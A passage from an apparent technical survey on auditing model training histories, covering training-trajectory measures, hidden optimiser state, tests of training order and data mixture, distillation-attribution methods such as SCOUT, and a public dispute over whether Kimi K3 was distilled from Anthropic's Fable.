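Two of the runs, both with 410-million-weight models, had a sudden spike in loss during training and an unusual final accuracy. Their trajectories helped explain an anomaly that was already visible at the endpoint.

Consistency across seeds makes the exact run harder to identify, but it could make the recipe easier to identify. Suppose two recipes give average straightness values of 0.70 and 0.72. If the values vary by 0.05 across seeds, the recipes' results overlap almost completely, but if they vary by only 0.002, one measurement is enough to tell the recipes apart. An auditor has a more serious problem when different recipes also produce the same trajectory.

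Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with three architectures, two training datasets and between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Early in training, the models' predictions most resembled how often each word occurs overall. Later they most resembled how often each word follows the previous word, and then how often it follows progressively longer sequences. All the models went through this progression, so observing it reveals almost nothing about which dataset a developer used.

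Michaelov and colleagues compared each model with word frequencies from its own training data. Two models can go through the same phases while learning different word sequences, and a more specific measurement might detect that difference.

### Image classifiers on a shared path

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared a much wider range of recipes in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, data augmentation, seed and other settings. They saved about 70 checkpoints per run.

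If two checkpoints give class c the probabilities p(c) and q(c) on some image, the distance between their predictions is

−log Σ √(p(c) q(c)),

averaged over all images. Some networks train faster than others, so Mao and colleagues compared checkpoints that had made equal progress towards the correct labels. They then averaged the distance over the whole of training to get the distance between two trajectories.

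The predictions could vary in 450,000 dimensions, but three accounted for 76% of the structure in the distances between checkpoints. On test images, three accounted for 63%. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the path that other networks followed.

Architecture separated the trajectories most, followed by the optimiser and batch size. Most other choices made little difference. This is discouraging for an auditor, who will often know the architecture already and want to learn about the other training choices. Architecture also affected the final scores. The median test error was 39.7% for fully connected networks and 9.6% for large residual networks, so a panel of endpoint evaluations would contain much of the same information.

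The recipe did leave some trace. Convolutional networks trained with Adam followed different paths from those trained with ordinary gradient descent. Two paths can differ even when both lie close to the same low-dimensional surface.

A later study of weights, *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026), found clearer differences between optimisers. It measured how often individual weights kept moving in the same direction from one checkpoint to the next, and this measure had a correlation of 0.978 with straightness. The study then compared optimisers at the same training loss instead of the same step. For one image model, weights kept moving in the same direction most often with the SAM optimiser, and less often with Adam than with gradient descent over most of the range of losses they shared.

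These results are compatible with Mao and colleagues' findings, because networks can take different routes through weight space while their predictions follow nearly the same path. Wang and colleagues also found that gradient descent and another optimiser, AdaGrad, approached similar values at low loss.

### What the numbers depend on

The interval between checkpoints can determine the result. Without a saved middle checkpoint, run B has scores of 40 and 80, a total movement of 40 and a ratio of 1.0, the same as run A.

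Path lengths in weight space are especially sensitive to how often checkpoints are saved. In a random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Saving checkpoints a tenth as often makes the distance between consecutive checkpoints about √10 ≈ 3.2 times longer, but there are only a tenth as many distances to add up, so the measured path is about 3.2 times shorter. Pythia's weights moved roughly like a random walk late in training, so an auditor can't compare path lengths from runs with different checkpoint intervals without correcting for the difference.

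*Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) measured a related loss of detail in a 70-million-weight model with known optimiser states. Estimating the effect of a single training step from two checkpoints 250 to 1,000 steps apart recovered 41–51% of the true signal, while fitting a smooth curve through the saved weights recovered 92–94%. Interpolation can therefore help when the weights change smoothly, but it can't recover a brief change that began and ended between two checkpoints.

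Noise, by contrast, increases the measured path length. Suppose random sampling gives each benchmark score a standard deviation of 1 point. Two tests of an unchanged model will then differ by about 1.1 points on average. Testing it at 10 checkpoints would produce about 10 points of apparent movement, and testing it at 100 would produce about 112. Counts of lost answers grow in a similar way, because each extra checkpoint gives the model another chance to get a question right by luck. An auditor can test the same checkpoint several times to find out how much of the movement is real.

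The path length also depends on how we measure distance. Rescaling a network's weights can change its path length without changing any prediction. KL divergence avoids that problem but depends on the texts, so a model that changed only in how it writes code might barely seem to move on a set of news articles. Kishino and colleagues' approximation is also a squared distance, so adding up the divergences doesn't give a path length. For a straight path of length 1, the squared distance is 1 if we measure it in one piece, but the squares add up to only 0.1 if we divide it into ten equal pieces. Taking the square root of each divergence before adding solves this.

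Most of these measurements require the developer to have kept the checkpoints. Storing 154 checkpoints, as in Pythia's schedule, would take about 2.2 terabytes for a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, excluding the optimiser state. The auditor also needs evidence that the checkpoints are genuine and in the right order.

### Can descriptors identify a recipe?

No published study seems to have tested whether trajectory descriptors identify a known training recipe better than an endpoint panel, though a few come close. One of these, *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), compared SFT followed by reinforcement learning with a method that combines both kinds of data throughout training. The two-stage path had a straightness of 0.82 and a total turning angle of 369°, with a sharp turn where the stages met. The combined method's path had a straightness of 0.98 and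 a total turning angle of 58°.

Turns like this might help an auditor spot undisclosed changes of stage, but Cheng and colleagues calculated these figures from simplified projections of the paths. The two models also ended with different rewards, so an endpoint test might have distinguished them anyway.

Li and colleagues report a more closely matched pair of models. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-7B finished with a score of 39.7% when trained with GRPO and 40.1% when trained with SFT, but the GRPO model had lost 19.0% of the questions and the SFT model 15.7%. This doesn't give a general rule for recognising GRPO, because in the mathematics-focused version of the same model, SFT lost more questions than GRPO (19.0% against 16.3%).

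*Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (Städeli, Meynent and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest direct comparison between checkpoint measurements and scores. It tests whether saved weights help predict which of many image classifiers will end up most accurate, so that developers can stop training the others early. Choosing by current accuracy already worked well in groups of similar networks, but in more varied groups, predictions that used the weights came much closer to finding the best network. Checkpoints can therefore contain useful information that current scores lack, although predicting how a run will end is a different task from working out which recipe produced it.

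To test descriptors properly, researchers would need to train many models with each recipe, keep those whose endpoints match, and try to identify the recipes of new runs, first without descriptors and then with them. They should also compare descriptors with measurements of the final weights. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) notes that earlier studies accurately predicted training settings from simple statistics of a network's weights, such as their average and spread. If those statistics identified the recipes of matched models as well as descriptors did, an auditor with the final weights would have little reason to ask for earlier checkpoints.

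## Can internal measurements show that two runs are in the same training state?

Suppose an auditor has one checkpoint from each of two runs and wants to know whether the runs have reached the same training state. Matching scores aren't enough to show this, because models with matching scores may react differently to further training. One way to define a shared training state is that both checkpoints respond alike to a given kind of disturbance when training continues for a given number of steps.

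Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, proposes this definition as a standard of evidence. Whether two checkpoints count as equivalent under it always depends on the test. They might respond alike to a change in one training setting but differently to new data, or alike for 500 steps but differently after 5,000. The definition also doesn't give a strict equivalence once we allow a tolerance. If responses within 0.5 of each other count as alike, a checkpoint with a response of 0.4 matches both one with 0 and one with 0.8, but those two don't match each other.

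### Why the weights aren't enough

The Adam optimiser stores two running averages for every weight, called moment estimates. With common settings, a new gradient g changes them as follows:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

Leaving out some small corrections, Adam then changes the weight by −η × m/√v, where η is the learning rate. Suppose two copies of a model have identical weights and v = 1, but m is 1 in the first copy and −1 in the second. If the next gradient is zero, the weight falls by about 0.9η in the first copy and rises by the same amount in the second. Before this step, neither testing the copies' answers nor comparing their weights could distinguish them.

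*Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics* (Qinyou Wang, 2026) describes a less obvious case. Suppose one copy has m = 1 and v = 1 while the other has m = 10 and v = 100. The ratio m/√v is 1 in both. If the next gradient is zero, the ratio falls to about 0.90 in both, so the copies still take the same step. If the next gradient is −1, the ratio becomes 0.80 in the first copy and 0.89 in the second, and their weights begin to differ.

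These averages affect later updates in real training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, took checkpoints from a language model with 77 million weights, slightly disturbed either the weights or one of Adam's averages, and continued training on the same batches as an undisturbed copy. Disturbing the weights at step 2,000 by 0.001% of their overall size changed the model's most likely next token at 35.7% of positions after 200 more steps, while the validation loss barely changed. Across ten checkpoints, disturbing either of Adam's averages by the same relative amount altered later updates about as much as disturbing the weights did.

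Kim tested the effect of restarting training without these averages after rescaling a model's weights in a way that left its function unchanged. When Adam restarted with empty averages, the rescaled model's perplexity was 0.277 higher than the unedited model's after 2,500 steps. When Kim kept the averages and rescaled them to match the weights, the gap was 0.058. The learning-rate schedules also differed, so the averages may not fully explain the smaller gap.

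The weights may carry a trace of the optimiser, but the evidence conflicts. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that models forget less during SFT if developers use the same optimiser as in pretraining. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) varied the mixture of AdamW and Muon in both stages and found little benefit from matching the mixtures. An auditor couldn't yet rely on this effect to identify the optimiser a developer used.

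### Does a checkpoint respond consistently?

The definition is useful only if a checkpoint responds in much the same way each time. Truong tested this with one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 97, in which 60 + 50 = 13. The models trained on half of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. The main experiment used ten random seeds, with two runs per seed that differed only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

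A rule fixed before these runs began selected 114 checkpoints and grouped those with similar training loss and similar overall weight size. From each checkpoint, Truong trained one copy with triple the usual weight decay for 200 steps and the normal amount afterwards. A control copy trained on the same batches with normal weight decay throughout. The response was

D = log₁₀(test loss with the disturbance / test loss without it),

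so a response of 0.3 means that the disturbance roughly doubled the test loss.

Truong repeated this three times per checkpoint, with new batches each time, and separated the variance between checkpoints from the variance between repetitions. The share due to the checkpoints after 500 steps was

0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.00945) ≈ 0.934,

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.894 to 0.967. One standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 in test loss between checkpoints, but only 1.25 between repetitions. The response was therefore a stable property of the checkpoint and not an accident of the data that followed.

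This share fell to 0.594 after 1,000 steps and 0.531 after 2,000, because the differences between repetitions grew much faster than the differences between checkpoints. An auditor could partly compensate by averaging three repetitions, which, if they are independent, would raise the share at 2,000 steps from 0.531 to about 0.77.

### Good predictions, poor matches

Repeated training takes a lot of compute, so it would be convenient to recognise the training state from measurements of the checkpoint. Truong calculated fifteen internal descriptors: five of the weight matrices, five of the model's activations and predictions, and five of its gradients and the next Adam update. Unlike trajectory descriptors, each needs only one checkpoint.

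Truong first tested whether the descriptors could predict responses within a run. Overall weight size, training loss and test loss already predict much of what the descriptors measure, so Truong used a quadratic formula to subtract that part. Subtracting each seed's average from the descriptors and the responses then left only differences between checkpoints with the same seed. A formula fitted on the other seeds predicted these differences in responses with a correlation of 0.33 to 0.46, depending on its settings. Shuffled data rarely did as well (p = 0.0005 to 0.005).

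The second test was whether the descriptors could help find checkpoints in different runs that would respond alike. For each checkpoint, a scoring formula chose a partner with a different seed and weight decay. One version of the formula used only the ordinary measurements, and another also used distances between the descriptors. Adding these distances reduced the average gap between partners' responses by 16.1%.

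That result may not show that the descriptors can identify a shared state, because extra measurements can improve a formula without containing anything new. If the descriptors are correlated with weight size and loss, they may just help the formula make better use of those. Truong therefore built a placebo that kept the part of each descriptor that the ordinary measurements predicted and swapped the remainder between seeds, so a checkpoint received the remainder from another run. This broke any connection between the remainder and the checkpoint's response. Truong then repeated the whole matching procedure.

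The median improvement in 100 placebo runs was 12.9%, and 30% of the runs equalled or exceeded the real improvement of 16.1%. A further comparison suggests that much of this improvement came from correlation with the ordinary measurements. Artificial descriptors that had the same correlation but were otherwise random gave a median placebo improvement of 11.4%, compared with 3.1% for pure noise.

Truong also ran a positive control to check whether the test could detect a signal. Truong gave the descriptors a known signal about the response and increased its strength until the real matches clearly beat the placebos. On a common scale, detection required a strength of 0.710, while the descriptors' own signal measured 0.092. Truong concludes that the test probably didn't fail because it was insensitive. That conclusion holds only for signals at least 7.7 times as strong as the one measured, so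 the test could have missed a real but weaker signal.

Successful prediction and failed matching are compatible. Here is an invented example with one descriptor and two runs:

| Descriptor | Response in run 1 | Response in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Within each run, the response increases by 0.1 when the descriptor increases by 1, so the descriptor perfectly predicts differences in response between checkpoints of the same run. But if we match checkpoints across the two runs by descriptor, the responses in each pair differ by 0.2. The correct match for the last checkpoint of run 1 is the first checkpoint of run 2, which has the same response, although their descriptors are as far apart as possible.

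Matching can also fail when the runs share a scale, if a second descriptor varies widely for reasons unrelated to the response. A prediction formula can give that descriptor no weight, but a distance that weights both descriptors equally will mostly reflect the irrelevant one. An auditor who hears that an internal measurement "predicts" a model's future learning should therefore ask whether it does so across independently trained models.

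Truong chose the descriptors partly from the same data used in the matching test, which covered one small task, one disturbance and responses after 500 steps. The test also doesn't show whether measurements between checkpoints would work better. Truong suggests describing a state by its responses to several different disturbances, then checking whether those responses predict its response to a new one, but this hasn't been tested.

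### States that behave alike and learn differently

Qinyou Wang develops a general theory of the same problem. Let x and y be two complete training states, including weights, optimiser averages and position in the data. Let B(x) be the present behaviour that someone has chosen to measure. A probe q is a fixed programme of further training followed by a measurement, and R_q(x) is its result. All states with the same B form what Wang calls a fibre, and the list of a state's probe results is its fingerprint. The theory defines two relations:

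- x and y differ in a hidden way if B(x) = B(y) but R_q(x) ≠ R_q(y) for at least one probe.
- x and y are predictively equivalent if R_q(x) = R_q(y) for every probe in the chosen family.

Predictively equivalent states stay equivalent if they receive the same further training, because that training followed by any probe is itself a longer probe, and the two states already agree on every probe. If the states are known to agree only over a limited horizon, each step of shared training shortens the guaranteed horizon by one step. To be sure that two states will agree for 500 steps after 200 steps of shared training, an auditor has to know that they agree for 700 steps now.

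Wang tested parts of the theory on two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Training changed only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen base model. The experiments used text from three domains in different orders. Wang first identified a few "visible" directions that captured the immediate effects of training, then measured how much of the later response they explained.

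At the first of two horizons, the visible directions accounted for a median of 60.3% of the response, measured by squared size. Another 24.0% came from other differences between states but affected the models along the same output directions. The remaining 15.7% affected the models in new ways. At the second horizon, the figures were 67.2%, 19.7% and 13.1%. In both models, the immediate reactions to training only partly explained the later ones.

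Several stronger predictions failed or had mixed results:

- **Order of training.** Wang trained models on domains A and B in both orders, brought them back to a common reference point, and looked for a lasting difference. The effect was too small to distinguish from measurement noise (p = 0.17). This doesn't show that order had no effect.
- **Reaching matched Adam states.** The theory describes Adam states with different averages but the same immediate step. Short sequences of real gradients could produce such states for all six tested seeds in Mistral, but for none in Qwen under the criterion chosen in advance.
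- **Revealing the difference.** In Mistral, all twelve tests with new gradients separated the matched states, while zero gradients never did. But the direction of the separation depended on the new data, and its measured size was between about 6 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. This confirms the mechanism without showing that it would noticeably change a model's answers.
- **Scaling with the learning rate.** In a simplified network, the theory predicted that one effect of task order would grow as the learning rate to the power 1.5. The estimate was 1.506, but four related checks narrowly missed their limits.

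*Training, learning and inference* (Mian Wang, 2026) examines thirteen training histories of nanoGPT, a small open-source language model. It compares checkpoints from different runs that were similar in loss, accuracy, training step, the margin between right and wrong answers, or the scale of the final normalisation layer. Checkpoints that matched on one or several of these measures could still develop differently later in training. For example, one might keep an ability while another lost it and later recovered it.

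Mian Wang also applied the same weight update to different checkpoints and found that it affected their answers differently. In three tests, pausing changes to the weights or optimiser delayed an ability's appearance by 800 to 1,800 steps, but changing the limit on gradient size didn't reproduce the delays. The paper shows that checkpoints can match and later diverge, but it doesn't report how closely they matched or how often they diverged.

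### Do hidden differences record the past?

Two training states can learn differently without containing a record of different training data. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, analysed simple recurrent networks, which process a sequence by repeatedly updating an internal state. In the simplest version, four numbers determine the network's current behaviour, and six more affect only how it learns. Two networks with the same first four numbers gave identical outputs before further training. During that training, one improved steadily while the other stalled for a while.

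Ger and Barak then trained a network on task A, task B and task A again. If the six hidden numbers depended on its training history, they should have differed between the end of the first round of A and the end of the second. With plain gradient descent, all ten numbers returned to their values from the first round, so they could not reveal the training on B. The network's starting weights had fixed which hidden values went with each solution. When Ger and Barak added random errors to the training targets, the hidden numbers drifted while the visible ones stayed almost unchanged, so whether the hidden numbers reflected the training history depended on the learning method.

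Knowing a run's training history may also add little once its current state has been measured thoroughly. In the nanoGPT study, Mian Wang tried to predict how an update would affect particular answers. Adding information about past training did not consistently improve predictions that already used the current weights and Adam averages, how close each answer was to changing, and how the update acted on that answer.

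Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, tested this more directly. They trained small networks on sequences of tasks that were repetitive, diverse or conflicting, then trained copies of each network for 100 updates on a new task and measured how fast the loss fell. A prediction based on 748 measurements of the current checkpoint had an average error of 1.328. Adding a compact summary of the history raised the error to 1.612, probably because the formula overfitted its small training sample.

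The final test used only six histories, so this result can't rule out a modest benefit. Hofmann and Mäder estimate that reliably detecting a 10% improvement would take about 195 to 276 histories. They also checked that their 100-update test could detect known changes. Its response grew as they rescaled the weights by larger amounts, and it detected a reset of inactive neurons immediately afterwards. It didn't detect the reset 100 or 200 updates later, but a smaller effect appeared after 300, which they couldn't explain.

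The history was more useful for predicting far ahead from an early checkpoint. In a separate set of 1,560 runs of up to 240 passes through the data, a forecast of final error made from the history after 12 passes was 30.3% more accurate than using the current error as the forecast. After 48 passes, the two methods were indistinguishable in accuracy.

### What might carry over to large models

In the test closest to ordinary language-model training, Liu and colleagues repeated their disturbance on an OLMo 2 model with 1.5 billion weights. The model's answers again changed while its loss stayed almost the same, but the effect was much smaller. After 1,000 steps, the disturbed copies had a different most likely token at 2.3% of positions, compared with about 27% at the small model's sensitive checkpoint.

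Liu and colleagues also tried to predict from internal measurements which checkpoints would be sensitive. Across ten checkpoints of one small-model run, their sensitivity score had a correlation of 0.64 with how far the later updates separated, compared with 0.98 for the learning rate alone. When they tested predictions on seeds they hadn't used for fitting, adding the score to simple measurements improved two predictions and worsened two others. As in the modular-addition experiment, an internal measurement that looked informative did not consistently improve predictions across runs.

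An auditor would also have to control the data. In a version of the OLMo test with a different combination of optimisers, training two identical copies on different data changed the most likely token at 8.7% of positions after 1,000 steps, while disturbing the starting state changed it at 1.9% at most. An auditor who gave each model different batches could easily mistake the effect of the batches for a difference in training state. This mistake is harder to avoid in reinforcement learning experiments, such as the comparison of RLVR after SFT and after OPD, because identical questions don't guarantee identical training data.

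None of these studies has tested whether internal measurements can match complete checkpoints from independently trained large language models. The 7-billion-weight experiments changed only adapters, and the modular-addition study used a single layer. Repeating the full modular-addition design would take a lot of compute, because its 114 checkpoints required 684 continuations of 2,000 steps each, more than twice as many steps as the original 20 runs. A smaller test is more practical. Six continuations of 500 steps from one checkpoint would add only 3% to a pretraining run of 100,000 steps, although the developer would still need comparison runs with known histories.

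## What can targeted tests recover from a finished model?

An auditor who can't match two complete training states may still be able to answer a narrower question about one of them. Finished models often contain evidence about their training that benchmarks don't measure. For example, the public model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained, according to its documentation, on a deduplicated copy of the Pile, a large text collection. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) reports very strong evidence that the model was trained on the original Pile instead. The test needed only the probabilities the model assigns to text and a record of the training data's order.

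Tests like this need different amounts of access. Some use only a model's outputs, while others need its activations or its weights.

### Testing for a known training order

Language models tend to remember recent training examples better than older ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues call this kind of memory a palimpsest, after parchment on which newer writing covers older writing without fully erasing it. A developer who suspects that someone else's product runs on a modified copy of their model can take a sample of their own training examples and measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. They can then check whether examples from later in training tend to get higher probabilities.

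The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is statistically independent of the developer's training run. If the developer shuffled the data before training, each example's position was random, so an independent model could favour the later examples only by luck. This is true even if that model learned from the same texts in a different order.

To calculate a p-value, the developer can shuffle the recorded positions many times and count how often the correlation is at least as high as the real one. If none of 999 shuffles reaches it, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. A formula gives the same kind of answer without the shuffling. If ρ is the rank correlation between probability and position across n examples, then

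t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)),

and a standard table converts t into a p-value. The correlations in these tests were typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the number of examples matters a great deal. With ρ = 0.01, 10,000 examples give t ≈ 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, while a million examples give t ≈ 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³. For pythia-2.8b-deduped, the p-value was 10⁻⁶⁰.

Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. Subtracting the log-probability that an unrelated model assigns to each text removes much of this noise and cuts the number of queries needed about tenfold.

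Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 public models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of them. In the three Pythia derivatives with the weakest results, fine-tuning had weakened the evidence but also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their loss was 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for the models they came from.

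The trace also lasted through further pretraining. The order of OLMo 7B's first pass through its data was still detectable after another 544 billion tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For a later version, OLMo 1.7, the p-value was below 10⁻⁴ after another 2.3 trillion tokens. These tests required large numbers of query tokens, 64 million and 256 million respectively. The test can also work on a service that returns only text, because the developer can estimate the probabilities from the tokens the model produces.

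A low p-value shows that the suspect model depends on the developer's run, but not how. Someone may have copied the weights or trained a new model on published data in the published order. The test also can't discover an unknown order, because someone has to supply the order to test. A developer who doesn't want to publish the full order could disclose only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

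### Tests that need only a sample of text

The problem is harder if the developer can't query the suspect model and has only some text that it may have written. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two approaches. The first counts how many sequences of eight tokens the text shares with each training batch, then checks whether later batches have more matches. They tested it on text from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, using the order of its first 100,000 batches. These are the median p-values:

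| Amount of text | Model at step 100,000 | After 10,000 more steps | After 43,000 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million tokens | 0.025 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 6.4 million tokens | 0.0020 | 0.093 | 0.42 |
| 19.2 million tokens | 0.00026 | 0.044 | 0.29 |

With 640,000 tokens, the median was 0.30 even at step 100,000. This approach is useless for a few social media posts, but it might help estimate how much of a whole platform's text came from one model.

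The second approach needs far less text but more computation. The developer repeats the last part of training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the suspect text is unusually probable under the original model compared with the reshuffled copies. In experiments with very small models, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens. But the test lost its power once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as were used in the original pretraining.

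The Allen Institute had trained three versions of OLMo 2 on different shuffles of the same final 50 billion tokens, so Kuditipudi and colleagues could try the second approach on a larger model without retraining it. With 640 tokens from the 7-billion-weight model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. These p-values are approximate and vary a lot because each trial had only two comparison models.

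### Which teacher did a model learn from?

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's answers and may pick up some of the teacher's writing habits, though it doesn't inherit the teacher's weights. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* introduces SCOUT, which looks for these habits using only text from the student and a list of candidate teachers.

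SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five labels. This captures habits such as Llama 3.3's headings like "Step 1" and Qwen3-8B's frequent use of "let me". SCOUT averages the counts over each candidate's answers to make a profile, and discards the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates. It then measures how far the student's answers are from each profile.

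The nearest profile isn't always the right one, because some candidates write in a generic style that is close to everybody's. SCOUT therefore compares the student's distance from a candidate with the other candidates' distances from it:

Z = (student's distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of their distances.

Suppose a student's distance is 0.40 from teacher A and 0.35 from teacher B. If the other candidates average 0.60 from A and 0.38 from B, with a spread of 0.10 in both cases, the student's scores are −2.0 for A and −0.3 for B. SCOUT selects A because its score is lower, even though B is nearer. If the two lowest scores are too close, SCOUT doesn't select a teacher.

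The main test used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and twelve public models that other groups made by training those two further, mostly with reinforcement learning. SCOUT picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all fourteen models, on each of four sets of prompts. It also correctly found that the undistilled versions of the first two did not match DeepSeek-R1.

In a controlled test, SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the experimenters removed the true teacher from the list, SCOUT never named a wrong one. Zero errors in 19 independent trials would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%, and these trials were not fully independent because students shared base models and teachers.

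The results also depended on how many patterns SCOUT discarded. On one set of conversation prompts, it identified all twelve further-trained models when it discarded 10% or 15% of patterns, but only five at 5% and one at 25%. At 25%, it also named a wrong teacher for at least 13 of the 19 mathematics students when the true teacher was missing. An auditor should therefore fix this setting in advance and test it on models with known teachers.

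The researchers also followed thirteen public sequences of checkpoints with five teachers. Olmo 3's SFT data included answers from DeepSeek-R1, and OLMo 2's included answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models moved towards the documented teacher's style during SFT and were still closer to it than the base model was after DPO and reinforcement learning, a pattern that held in all 68 measurements after distillation. These results show how long the style lasts, but they don't measure how often an auditor would identify the teacher, because the researchers already knew the teacher and had the base model for comparison.

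### How the evidence of distillation disappears

SCOUT works much less well when the list of candidate teachers includes close relatives of the real one. For seven models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, it chose DeepSeek-R1 every time from the original ten candidates, but only once after six other models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 were added. DistillDetect, an older method that compares the student with a checkpoint from before the distillation, still got six of the seven right. An earlier checkpoint can therefore help identify the teacher when current outputs can't, provided it predates the distillation. When DistillDetect used an already distilled checkpoint as its reference in the main test, it identified the teacher for only three of the twelve further-trained models.

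A second round of SFT can hide the first teacher. The researchers trained students of one teacher on 800 answers from another, in 36 combinations. By a quarter of the way through this second round, SCOUT identified the new teacher every time. In a separate set of 18 runs, they removed the new teacher from the list of candidates to test whether SCOUT could still detect the old one. It did so in all 18 runs after 2% of the second round, but in only six by the end, the number expected from guessing among three candidates.

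A developer could hide distillation by switching to a weaker teacher, but the switch also lowered the students' median accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, by 10.5 and 13.6 percentage points.

The accuracy of any test of outputs is also limited by how much the outputs from different training histories differ. Let d be the total variation distance between the output distributions of two training histories, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. If the two histories are equally likely beforehand, no test can identify the right one more than (1 + d)/2 of the time. With d = 0.2, for example, the best possible test is right 60% of the time. The second-teacher experiment doesn't prove that d had become small, because a better test might still have found the first teacher.

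### A public dispute over distillation

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a preview of its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026. On July 22, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (post reproduced in ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？*, 2026). He also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale.

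According to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record.

Some of the public evidence came from K3's outputs. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude, the name of Anthropic's models. It also cites an analysis in which Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 did this in a significant share of its answers.

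Answers like these make it more likely that K3's training data contained text written by Claude, but they don't show how the text got there. Moonshot could have collected it deliberately, or it could have come from web pages or from another model that had learned from Claude. To interpret Greenblatt's result, we would need to know how often models that weren't deliberately distilled from Claude call themselves Claude.

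Xian's argument makes it implausible that Moonshot trained all of K3 on Fable's answers after July 1, but a developer can add a short SFT stage to a nearly finished model. The argument also doesn't address training on older Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Proof that Moonshot collected these exchanges wouldn't establish that it used them to train K3.

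SCOUT would have trouble settling the dispute because it did worst when the candidates were closely related, and the candidates here would have to include Fable, older Claude models and other models trained on their answers. It might show that K3 writes like some Claude model, but Kratsios's claim was specifically about Fable.

### Activations that reveal the order of training

An auditor with access to a model's internal activity may be able to tell which facts the model learned recently. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on six datasets in turn. The datasets contained questions and answers about different famous people, with each name replaced by a random alias so that the model couldn't use what it already knew.

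They then asked a new kind of question about each alias, recorded the activations, and averaged them over all the people in each dataset. The six averages lined up along one direction in activation space, in the order the model was trained on the datasets. They calculated this direction from two training runs, and it also put the datasets in the right order in two other runs with different aliases.

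It is harder to tell when the model learned about one person. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations for some of the people and tested them on others. The probes distinguished people in the first dataset from those in the sixth with over 90% accuracy, but they were less accurate between neighbouring datasets, especially the early ones. Probes did no better than guessing (50%) on the model before fine-tuning, or on a model trained on all six datasets mixed together from the start.

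New probes could still detect the trace with about 63% accuracy after 30 more passes through all six datasets mixed together. That is too inaccurate to rely on for one person, but an auditor could combine the results for many people from the same dataset. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 100 people would be right more than 99% of the time.

But a dataset's position along the direction depends on more than when the model first trained on it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one of the earlier datasets again, that dataset moved to the most recent position, and the order of others sometimes reversed. Training on a dataset for 15 passes instead of 5 also made it look more recent. An auditor could therefore mistake a heavily used dataset for one used late in training.

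The auditor also needs to know which facts belong together and to have examples with known dates for training the probes. They could create these examples by fine-tuning their own copy of the base model. The effect also appeared in three small Qwen2.5 models and in Llama-3.1-8B, where training changed only small added matrices and the probes reached about 85%. But these experiments covered short fine-tuning stages on similar datasets, so they don't show that probes could date the stages of an ordinary pretraining run.

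### Estimating the data mixture from the weights

A fine-tuned model's weights can also contain evidence of how much of each kind of data it learned from. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning and labelled samples of each kind of data the developer might have used.

WARP is based on the idea that fine-tuning should move the weights in the direction favoured by the most common data. It creates 15 artificial checkpoints between the base model and the fine-tuned one. In the simplest version, these lie on a straight line between the two sets of weights. At each checkpoint, WARP calculates how each sample would change the weights and how far that change points towards the fine-tuned model.

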